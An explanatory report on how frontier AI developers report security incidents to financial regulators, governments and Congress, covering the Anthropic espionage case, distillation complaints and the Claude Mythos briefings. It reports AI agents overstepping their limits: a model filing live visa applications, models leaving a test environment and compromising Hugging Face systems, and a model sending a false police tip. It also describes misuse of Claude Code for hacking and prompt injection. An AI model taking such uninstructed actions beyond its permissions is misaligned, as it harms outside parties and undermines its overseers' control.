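# How frontier AI developers report security incidents to financial regulators, governments and legislatures

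## What counts as an incident, and who can be told

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some laws define them by their computing power and revenue. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had to tell an authority when something goes wrong, but the duty is recent for AI developers, and the laws use different terms for what must be reported. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act of a "serious incident".

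These terms do not share a definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted a working one that includes both events that caused real-world harm and events that could have but did not. US federal guidance of October 2026 instead treats near-misses separately, defining them as events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A definition based on harm also does not specify who did what to whom, although that usually determines which authority has an interest in the event.

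### Attack, misuse and loss of control

An attack on the developer is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody disrupts a computer system or gains unauthorised access to it or its information, as when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023. Misuse means that an outside person or group uses the developer's model to do harm, for example a state-backed group that runs hacking operations through several customer accounts. In a control incident, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools) takes significant actions that break the limits set for it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but filed visa applications on the live State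 Department website.

Officials first proposed a different division. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggested two categories. One covered attacks on an AI system, such as theft of a model or corruption of its training data. The other covered what the system itself does, through misuse or malfunction. NIST's later plans roughly keep these categories. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part of its revised guidance for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with a separate document for highly capable agents in training and testing.

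Misuse and malfunction are awkward to group together for reporting because the developer's role differs. In a misuse case, the developer is a witness, and the police or an intelligence agency can pursue the culprit. When the model itself malfunctions, in what is called a control incident, the developer must account for what happened and also holds most of the evidence.

The classification depends on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the federal guidance treats an action as instructed if it came from a prompt injection, meaning commands that an attacker has planted in material the model reads. Two agents could therefore do the same damage to the same victim but fall into different classes, and they could be told apart only from the developer's logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents.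 What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts this among the guidance's blind spots. The author has a product to sell, but the complaint is fair from a victim's point of view, because the repair work is the same either way.

One event can also belong to two classes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which develops open-source models and tools. This was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, which had its own evidence and potentially its own duties to report. An event can also be both an attack and misuse, if a thief copies a model and then uses it. By contrast, a rule written only around unauthorised access might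 not have covered the visa applications at all, since the State Department said that its systems were never compromised.

### OpenAI's breach of 2023

Before these rules existed, a developer could keep an attack to itself. Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April and also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

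The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about fifteen months after that meeting, from a New York Times investigation. Other papers also carried the story, including The Star, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The account relies on two anonymous sources, who said the executives had kept the news private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought national security was not at risk, since they took the hacker for a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to another state. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

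After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal political, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach. The FBI is better placed than a software company to judge whether an intruder works for a foreign state, though the executives may well have been right that this one did not.

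### The reporting channels

A reporting channel is a route by which news of an incident reaches an authority, directly or through someone else. Channels differ most in who initiates them and what the recipient can do afterwards. The table shows the usual arrangements, but particular statutes and contracts vary. A "supervisor" here is an authority with ongoing oversight of a firm, such as a central bank that oversees commercial banks.

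| Channel | Who starts it | Compulsory? | Confidential? | What the recipient can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory report to an agency | The developer | Yes, once the event fits the legal definition | Usually, though agencies may publish summaries | Ask for more, alert other agencies, seek penalties where the statute provides them |
| Notice or briefing to a supervisor | Either side | For firms under supervision; otherwise voluntary | Usually | Question, warn or direct the firms it supervises |
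| Securities filing | The company | For companies with public reporting duties, if the fact is material | No | The regulator can investigate or sue; investors can sell or sue |
| Evidence to a legislative committee | Usually the committee | Only under subpoena | Public at an open hearing; otherwise the committee decides | Publish findings, draft laws, refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| Contact with law enforcement | Either side | Usually voluntary for a victim; investigators can obtain compulsory orders | At first; evidence may come out in court | Investigate, seize evidence, bring charges |
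| Notice to the affected party | The developer | Sometimes, under a contract or a data-breach law | Only if a contract or law binds the recipient | Contain the damage, keep its own logs, tell the authorities, sue |
| Public post | The developer | Rarely | No | Anyone can read it; officials can follow up with the powers they already have |

In securities law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A serious control incident might therefore not be material if it has no financial consequence, while a minor one might be if it frightens a large customer. Reporting to a bank regulator also leaves a gap, because a regulator that learns of a dangerous model can tell banks to prepare for it but has no general authority over the company that built it.

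There are also two voluntary routes, one to government and one between developers. The October 2026 guidance asks developers to share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency after making their legally required reports. It also asks them to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it only passed through to reach another target. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, but notes that details of its use are unclear.

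Confidentiality matters because a good report can be used against the company that files it. The report records which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. A company with competent lawyers will therefore be tempted to report late and say little. Legislators can respond with a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report in good faith from some of the legal consequences, but this may also protect a company that was careless.

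### Delays, and when a deadline starts

The detection delay is the time between an event and the developer's discovery of it. The notification delay is the time between that discovery and the developer's notice to the affected party or authority. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar puts the detection delay at 72 days. Anthropic notified the police in early October, within days of the discovery. Nearly all of the wait came from slow detection, so a stricter reporting deadline would have done little to shorten it.

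A third interval, the relay delay, runs from when the first recipient gets the news until it reaches somebody able to act on it. The developer does not control this delay but can lengthen it by writing to the wrong address. An official may need to work out which agency is responsible, or whether the law allows the material to be shared further. Published figures often merge the intervals. According to the same TechRadar piece, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Readers cannot tell from that total alone whether OpenAI took a long time to detect the breach or to report it.

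Legal deadlines depend on these distinctions, because a statute has to name the moment from which time runs. Suppose an agent enters an outside system on 1 March. The developer discovers this on 10 May, investigates, and decides on 24 May that the event meets the legal definition. Under a 72-hour rule:

- If time runs from the event, the report was due on 4 March, 67 days before anybody at the company knew.
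- If time runs from discovery, it is due on 13 May.
- If time runs from the decision that the event qualifies, it is due on 27 May.

All three deadlines allow the same number of hours but start at different points. A deadline that runs from the event encourages developers to monitor well, but they may miss it without knowing there is anything to report. Discovery is a more natural starting point, but it doesn't penalize poor monitoring, and people may disagree about whether discovery means an automated alert that nobody reads, an engineer's suspicion, or a confirmed finding. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had committed in May. A deadline that runs from the company's decision spares authorities many false alarms, but it lets the company control when the clock starts unless the law also requires a prompt decision.

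### What a congressional committee can compel

Several of the cases went through the US Congress, whose letters to companies look similar but differ more than they appear to. The House and the Senate each have the power to investigate, and they delegate it to committees. A committee must stay within its jurisdiction and have a legislative purpose, though courts interpret "legislative purpose" broadly.

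Individual members do not have that power. They are entitled only to voluntary cooperation, according to a 2017 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on requests to the executive branch. On 10 August 2026, twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about its testing breach, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The letter set a deadline of 24 August, with no legal penalty for missing it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or issue a subpoena, which is why a companion letter asked the Republican Speaker of the House to arrange hearings.

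Complying with a request from a committee's chair is also voluntary, but a subpoena can follow. Almost every House committee lets its chair issue one without a committee vote, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do this without the ranking member's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Committees get most of their information through staff contacts, briefings and documents provided voluntarily.

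An invitation to a hearing does not compel attendance either, though failing to appear is embarrassing. Testimony is often under oath. A committee can also take it in closed session or, if it has the authority, by deposition, a private sworn interview that its lawyers may conduct. Closed testimony is less confidential than a regulator's file, because a majority vote of the committee is normally enough to release it.

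Only a subpoena creates a legal duty to appear before Congress or produce documents. A recipient who wants to challenge one generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance, and must instead refuse to comply and argue the point when Congress tries to enforce it. Congress can refer the refusal for prosecution as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department claims discretion over whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. Congress can also sue for a court order, which is more likely to yield the information. Each chamber also has the power to arrest and detain a defiant witness, but neither appears to have used it since the 1930s.

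Wilfully false statements are a crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence also covers interviews with staff in an investigation under a committee's authority. The statute less clearly covers a reply to a group of individual members, so whether a letter comes from a committee or from individual members may affect the risk of answering misleadingly as well as the risk of not answering.

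A congressional committee cannot fine a developer for a late report or order it to fix a model, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement. A committee can also seek information from the agencies that received the developer's reports. A federal statute entitles any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, to request information from executive agencies on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. Minority members of the House committee could once make these requests without the chair, but since 2023 a House order has required the chair to be one of the seven.

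## Anthropic's 2025 espionage disclosure and the House Homeland Security Committee

The main misuse case to reach Congress began with a voluntary report. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing five weeks later, without needing a subpoena.

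### What Anthropic found and whom it told

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and got into a handful of them. It used the model to look for weaknesses in the targets' systems, break in and sort the stolen data. Anthropic attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the model. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In a shorter post, Anthropic said they did this at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They also had to check the results, because the model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery.

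Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified, coordinated with "authorities" and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It also told industry partners. It did not name the authorities, and "as appropriate" does not make clear how many of the thirty targets received a warning. The public learned of the espionage about two months after Anthropic detected it.

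Anthropic later told Congress that it had noticed the campaign within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. A victim attacked on the first day could therefore have waited up to 24 days for a warning. By comparison, the model needed only two to six hours in the company's example of a database theft.

### Evidence that outsiders could not check

Security researchers soon objected that they could verify very little of this. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which threat reports normally include. These are traces, such as a hostile domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher in Britain, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and had existing detections, and that the report contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *China's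 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A specialist who writes as djnn also pointed out, in The Stack, that Anthropic had not named the attackers' tools, described the stolen information or explained how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. The company did not want to make them public. This may be justified, because published indicators also show attackers which of their servers to abandon. But the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for a different group that it believed was using language models, so publication was at least possible. Private sharing also doesn't help hospitals or small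 manufacturers outside the agreements.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but complained that defenders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software framework that directed the model, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent covers only the tactical work done once the framework existed, so it overstates the model's share of the whole operation.

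Anthropic originally wrote in its post that the attack involved thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which is a far lower rate. Readers without access to the logs could not have found such an error themselves.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to the report with alarm, that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. Meta released open models, so LeCun also had an interest in how such models were regulated. Neither company's interest settles whether the campaign happened as Anthropic described it, and legislators could not verify this from the published report.

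### The committee's letter and hearing

On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify on 17 December. Three Republican chairmen signed the letter: Andrew Garbarino for the full committee, and Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen for two of its subcommittees. They copied in the senior Democrats. Their account of the campaign came from Anthropic's report and press coverage, so the committee started with roughly the information that was already public. Google and Quantum XChange, an encryption company, received similar requests, according to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

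Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen, a Google vice president responsible for security engineering; Eddy Zervigon, the chief executive of Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. All four took an oath. According to the official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the hearing lasted about two and a half hours, with a break for votes. It also covered quantum computing, cloud services, chip exports, immigration and the power supply for data centres.

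Graham added to the public account. Besides the two-week detection delay, he disclosed that the company had given its technical indicators to other frontier developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. He gave some of the grounds for blaming China, including the group's infrastructure, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese day, including the lunch break. He also estimated that the group had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

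Several members had trouble understanding who had been attacked. Morgan Luttrell of Texas asked whether the attackers might still be hiding inside the program, and Graham explained that nobody had broken into Anthropic. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyber attack "against our country". In his written testimony, Graham described the targets as the systems of foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic had not identified an American victim in its report or its testimony, and no member asked whether there was one.

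Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group was well resourced and had taken trouble to disguise its activity. He did not say how quickly Anthropic would catch the next such operation, though he mentioned improved detection tools and prototypes of an early-warning system in his written testimony.

The committee learned least about what the government had done with the warning. Dale Strong of Alabama asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and its agency CISA have into the misuse of AI tools. Graham was not familiar with the specifics. Brecheen asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, so that the committee could thank it. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. The printed record, which includes written answers from 2026, does not contain that follow-up.

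No agency official testified, so nobody at the hearing could confirm when the government had received Anthropic's warning or whether anybody had acted on it. The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, so it was well placed to investigate the delay in relaying the warning. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a written statement that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year and that he hoped its officials would appear soon.

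Graham asked Congress for better channels for developers to share signs of misuse with the government, similar to those in critical infrastructure sectors. When Troy Carter of Louisiana asked whether this was already happening fast enough, Graham replied that it should always happen "faster and more". He also wanted Congress to permanently establish the government's model-testing centre in law and to keep advanced chips from China.

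The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share data about cyber threats and vulnerabilities. It was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Shri Thanedar of Michigan asked the witnesses about a long-term renewal, and Coates and Hansen supported it.

Ogles closed by proposing a bipartisan working group with industry that would report back to the committee. He promised to contact each witness personally. Graham received only one written question afterwards, from James Walkinshaw of Virginia, about quantum computing. Graham used his answer to repeat his three requests.

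The committee gained a concrete case, a cooperative witness and an early description of a threat that its members might otherwise have considered hypothetical. These were useful for deciding what to legislate about, but the oversight was weak. Anthropic had chosen what to disclose, and the members did not ask for the indicators, the number of organisations warned or the names of the agencies, although they could have heard the sensitive parts in closed session.

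One argument for gentle questioning is that Anthropic did not have to publish anything, and a hostile hearing would have led other developers to keep quiet, as OpenAI had done after its 2023 breach. Ogles instead thanked the company for its report. But rewarding candour works only on companies already inclined to be candid, and a committee that relies on it cannot tell whether other developers had no comparable case or did not disclose one.

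Committees also cannot hold hearings on every case. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and the entry for it in Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, lists 37 group labels of the same kind as GTG-1002. A committee might examine one or two of these cases in public. The rest have to be reported to someone else, preferably an agency with staff who can read the technical data.

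### Complaints that Chinese firms copied US models

In February 2026 two developers complained that they had been harmed by the misuse of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill a model by sending it huge numbers of queries and collecting the answers.

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. It also released the memo publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The News quoted passages in which OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and developed code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.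 OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately about a year earlier, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic followed on 23 February with a public post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, about one per cent of Anthropic's total, to DeepSeek, the company OpenAI had singled out.

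These complaints are harder to assess than the espionage case. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could also produce, so Anthropic's claim depends on how it linked the accounts to one another and to the three companies. The legal wrong is also less obvious. Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and Fortune (2026) asked where such conduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Both developers were also asking for help against competitors, so a committee has good reason to want the underlying evidence.

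A legislature is nonetheless a sensible place to take such a complaint, because Congress can change export rules or put pressure on the executive branch, while a contract claim against a company in China may be hard to enforce. Google and xAI made the same accusation as Anthropic, according to Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher who testified to the Select Committee on 16 April. That month a White House memo also accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they detected such activity on their platforms, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported.

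Also in April, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, opened a joint investigation into Chinese-made AI models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The investigation covers the risk to those who adopt the models, so it may not test the developers' claims about how Chinese companies built them.

### The classified briefings of April 2026

Copying came up again when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Homeland Security Committee's staff in separate classified sessions on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide described the sessions as "proactive engagement" on the companies' new models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding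 from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The aide added that the sessions touched on the White House memo.

Both companies were warning the committee about what their models could do, not reporting an incident. A warning before any misuse gives legislators time to prepare, which they did not have with GTG-1002. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one at the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of regular contact with congressional staff. Garbarino told Axios that these meetings helped Congress ask the right questions.

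Classified briefings let a company speak more freely about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But outside researchers cannot challenge what the company says in them, the way Beaumont and Easterly did after the November report, and the staff have to rely on their own expertise or on help from the agencies. Access may also be uneven. Anthropic separately gave the committee a closed-door briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos, and CyberScoop reported that the committee's Democrats were requesting a classified briefing from the company.

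## Claude Mythos and the financial authorities

US officials warned the heads of large American banks about Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, sixteen days before Anthropic's classified session with the House committee's staff. The officials acted out of concern that the model could be misused, not in response to an attack.

Anthropic announced Mythos on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), over a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In another program, automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

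Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic described Mythos as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. Some press accounts, such as KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, instead describe it as a cybersecurity model designed to detect old flaws. The difference matters for the authorities because any developer that builds a good enough programming model may end up with a model with similar hacking ability. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a comparable jump.

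### Why central banks took an interest

Banks share much of their software and many of their suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. Many banks also rely on old systems. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 9 July that faster discovery and exploitation of flaws could affect the whole financial system through shared suppliers, software components and the infrastructure that finance depends on (Bailey, 2026).

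His letter also described how the model could cause outages without any attacker. Somebody has to assess each flaw that a model finds, then write, test and install a patch. Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software alone by 22 May. If banks and their suppliers rush through many more patches, they will make more mistakes, and some will cause outages. Nathanaël Benjamin, responsible for financial stability strategy at the Bank, made the same point to the committee five days later, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

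The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provided some independent evidence of Mythos's abilities. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review*, Mythos was the first model the Institute had tested to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Bailey cautioned that success in a simulation does not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank. The most advanced models were also expensive to run at scale and still struggled to work covertly for long periods, though he did not expect these limits to last.

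### The first warnings

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the bank chiefs to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in town for an industry meeting. The first accounts relied on anonymous sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

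Anthropic had been discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the announcement. The American authorities could therefore warn their banks on the day the public learned of the model, while other countries' authorities mostly had to catch up.

Speaking about the model at Columbia University on 15 April, Bailey said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". The remark was reported worldwide, though he went on to ask how far the new model would be able to identify weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

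Officials were already sharing what they knew at the April meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, would share available information among its members. He was calmer than Bailey and said there was no immediate attack or crisis. Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos* also reported a worry that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model.

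European supervisors doubted their own expertise. Verena Ross, chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority, said national and EU supervisors needed to "up our game" to examine what financial firms were doing and oversee their critical technology suppliers, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Bailey's request and the powers of the FSB

On 18 May, nearly six weeks after the meeting at the US Treasury, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the FSB. Two people familiar with the plan said that Bailey, the board's chair, had asked the company to discuss the model's capabilities with members. The Irish Times carried the full story in *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).

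The G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and the bodies that set standards for banking and other financial sectors. Its members include China and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, Britain and the large euro-area countries. Its small secretariat is in Basel.

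The board coordinates the work of its members and recommends policies, which the members carry out under their own laws. An interim review by the board (FSB, 2025) found that members had not fully, promptly and consistently implemented the agreed G20 reforms. The board has even less power over Anthropic, since it cannot demand a document from the company, set a deadline or punish a misleading answer.

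Its members have strong powers at home, but mainly over banks, insurers and markets. Some also have powers over technology suppliers. EU authorities named 19 companies as critical providers to the financial sector in November 2025, and Britain has a similar "critical third parties" regime. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in April the Treasury Committee criticised the British finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into that regime before the end of 2026. By mid-July four firms were about to enter it. These regimes cover companies that supply services to finance, so they would not obviously apply to a developer whose model is used by attackers but not by banks.

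### A warning about a capability

Press accounts of the planned briefing conflate incident reports, capability warnings and vulnerability disclosures. An incident report covers something that has happened, and its recipient needs to know when it happened, who was affected and whether it is still going on. A capability warning describes what a model could do, so that its recipient can prepare. A vulnerability disclosure gives whoever maintains the software enough technical detail to fix a flaw, and it usually stays secret until a patch exists.

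Anthropic had already been disclosing flaws through a separate route. It reported its published examples to the software's maintainers, who patched them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. Central bank governors have no use for the technical details of a bug in OpenBSD, and would have to keep them secure if they received them.

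Bailey reportedly asked for a discussion of the model's capabilities, so the briefing was a capability warning, perhaps illustrated with some findings. It was not an incident report, since nobody had described an attack on a bank using Mythos. Two news articles might lead a reader to think that Anthropic was about to hand over a list of security flaws in the world's banks. The Irish Times headline referred to a briefing on "cyber flaws exposed by Mythos", and the article opened with weaknesses in the financial system's defences. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* likewise described the subject as what the model "has been finding".

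The FSB's membership is another reason to doubt that Anthropic would have brought a list of unpatched flaws in banking software. Chinese officials sit on the board, and six months earlier Anthropic had accused a Chinese state-backed group of using its model for espionage. An American company would be unlikely to describe such flaws to them, and the White House would probably have objected.

It is also unclear whether the briefing happened. The FSB and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Financial Times on their recent communication. An FSB spokesperson told Reuters only that the board "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms" on emerging risks. Two days after the first report, an FSB official extended the invitation to AI developers in general, according to *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement* (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026).

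The board's members met in London on 1 June, which would have been a natural occasion for the briefing. In its statement on the meeting, the FSB (2026) wrote that regulators were concerned about powerful new models, which might sharply increase cyber risks, and warned that rushed patching could add to the problems. It did not mention Anthropic or a briefing. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that he had talked to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about Mythos, and that the model's progress had surprised the company too. Their conversation does not show that Anthropic briefed the board's 24 jurisdictions. Neither Anthropic nor the FSB appears to have confirmed the briefing publicly since.

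The silence may just be the usual confidentiality between supervisors and companies. But without even a date or a list of subjects, outsiders cannot judge whether the members learned anything beyond Anthropic's public announcement.

### The unauthorised access of April 2026

The authorities left less of a public record of the one actual incident involving Mythos. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without authorisation. The group communicated through a private online channel devoted to unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's report, the group had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used Mythos regularly since. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

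Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence so far of any effect on Anthropic itself. The wording suggests that the company may have learned of the access from journalists, but does not confirm this. If so, the access went undetected for about two weeks, until the users showed off what they had.

The unauthorized access was a cybersecurity incident, even if the users did no damage with the model. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI incidents, instead labels the event a "hazard" because nobody had reported any harm. That distinction would matter little to a financial supervisor, because Anthropic had justified the restricted release by the danger of the model spreading, and the restriction had failed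 on the first day. Fortune (2026) emphasized that outsiders had reached a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.

The OECD entry adds that authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia were intensifying their oversight, but names none of them. No authority appears to have said publicly that it questioned Anthropic about the access. Some may have questioned the company privately, particularly the American officials who were already talking to it. The reports of the planned FSB briefing do not list the episode among its subjects.

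The Bank of England's July evidence did not mention the April incident either. Bailey's letter described access to the most powerful models as "restricted to trusted partners". Benjamin told the committee that defenders typically get such capabilities before attackers, giving them time to find and patch weaknesses. Both statements describe the intended arrangement. The April incident was a reason to ask how well that arrangement worked, but the committee did not ask this in its questions about frontier AI and the companies that build it.

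### What the authorities published afterwards

The authorities' later publications mostly set out what banks should do. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on practical steps against AI-related cyber risk, covering governance, suppliers, fixing flaws and recovering from attacks. The same month, an industry group that the Bank co-chairs brought together firms, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, and in June it published guidance.

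In his July letter, Bailey wrote more about what might be needed if prevention failed. The Bank was considering whether banks should be able to do a "bare metal rebuild" of important systems, reconstructing them from scratch in an isolated environment, or have a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service. It also expected to give more weight in its stress tests to attacks that disrupt several firms at once.

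Two European publications followed in July. The ESRB (2026), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, found that the new models had "drastically increased" the risks to individual institutions and to the system. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a more measured bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, accepts that the models strengthen defence as well as attack, but argues that the costs may favour attackers. According to the bulletin, the medium-term risk depends partly on who has access to the best tools and enough computing power to run them.

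The FSB made its strongest statement at the end of August, when Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned about the risks from frontier models, particularly cyber risk. The FSB's (2026) accompanying press release called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" raised by the models. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reported that Bailey also asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms. By then, several developers had disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during testing.

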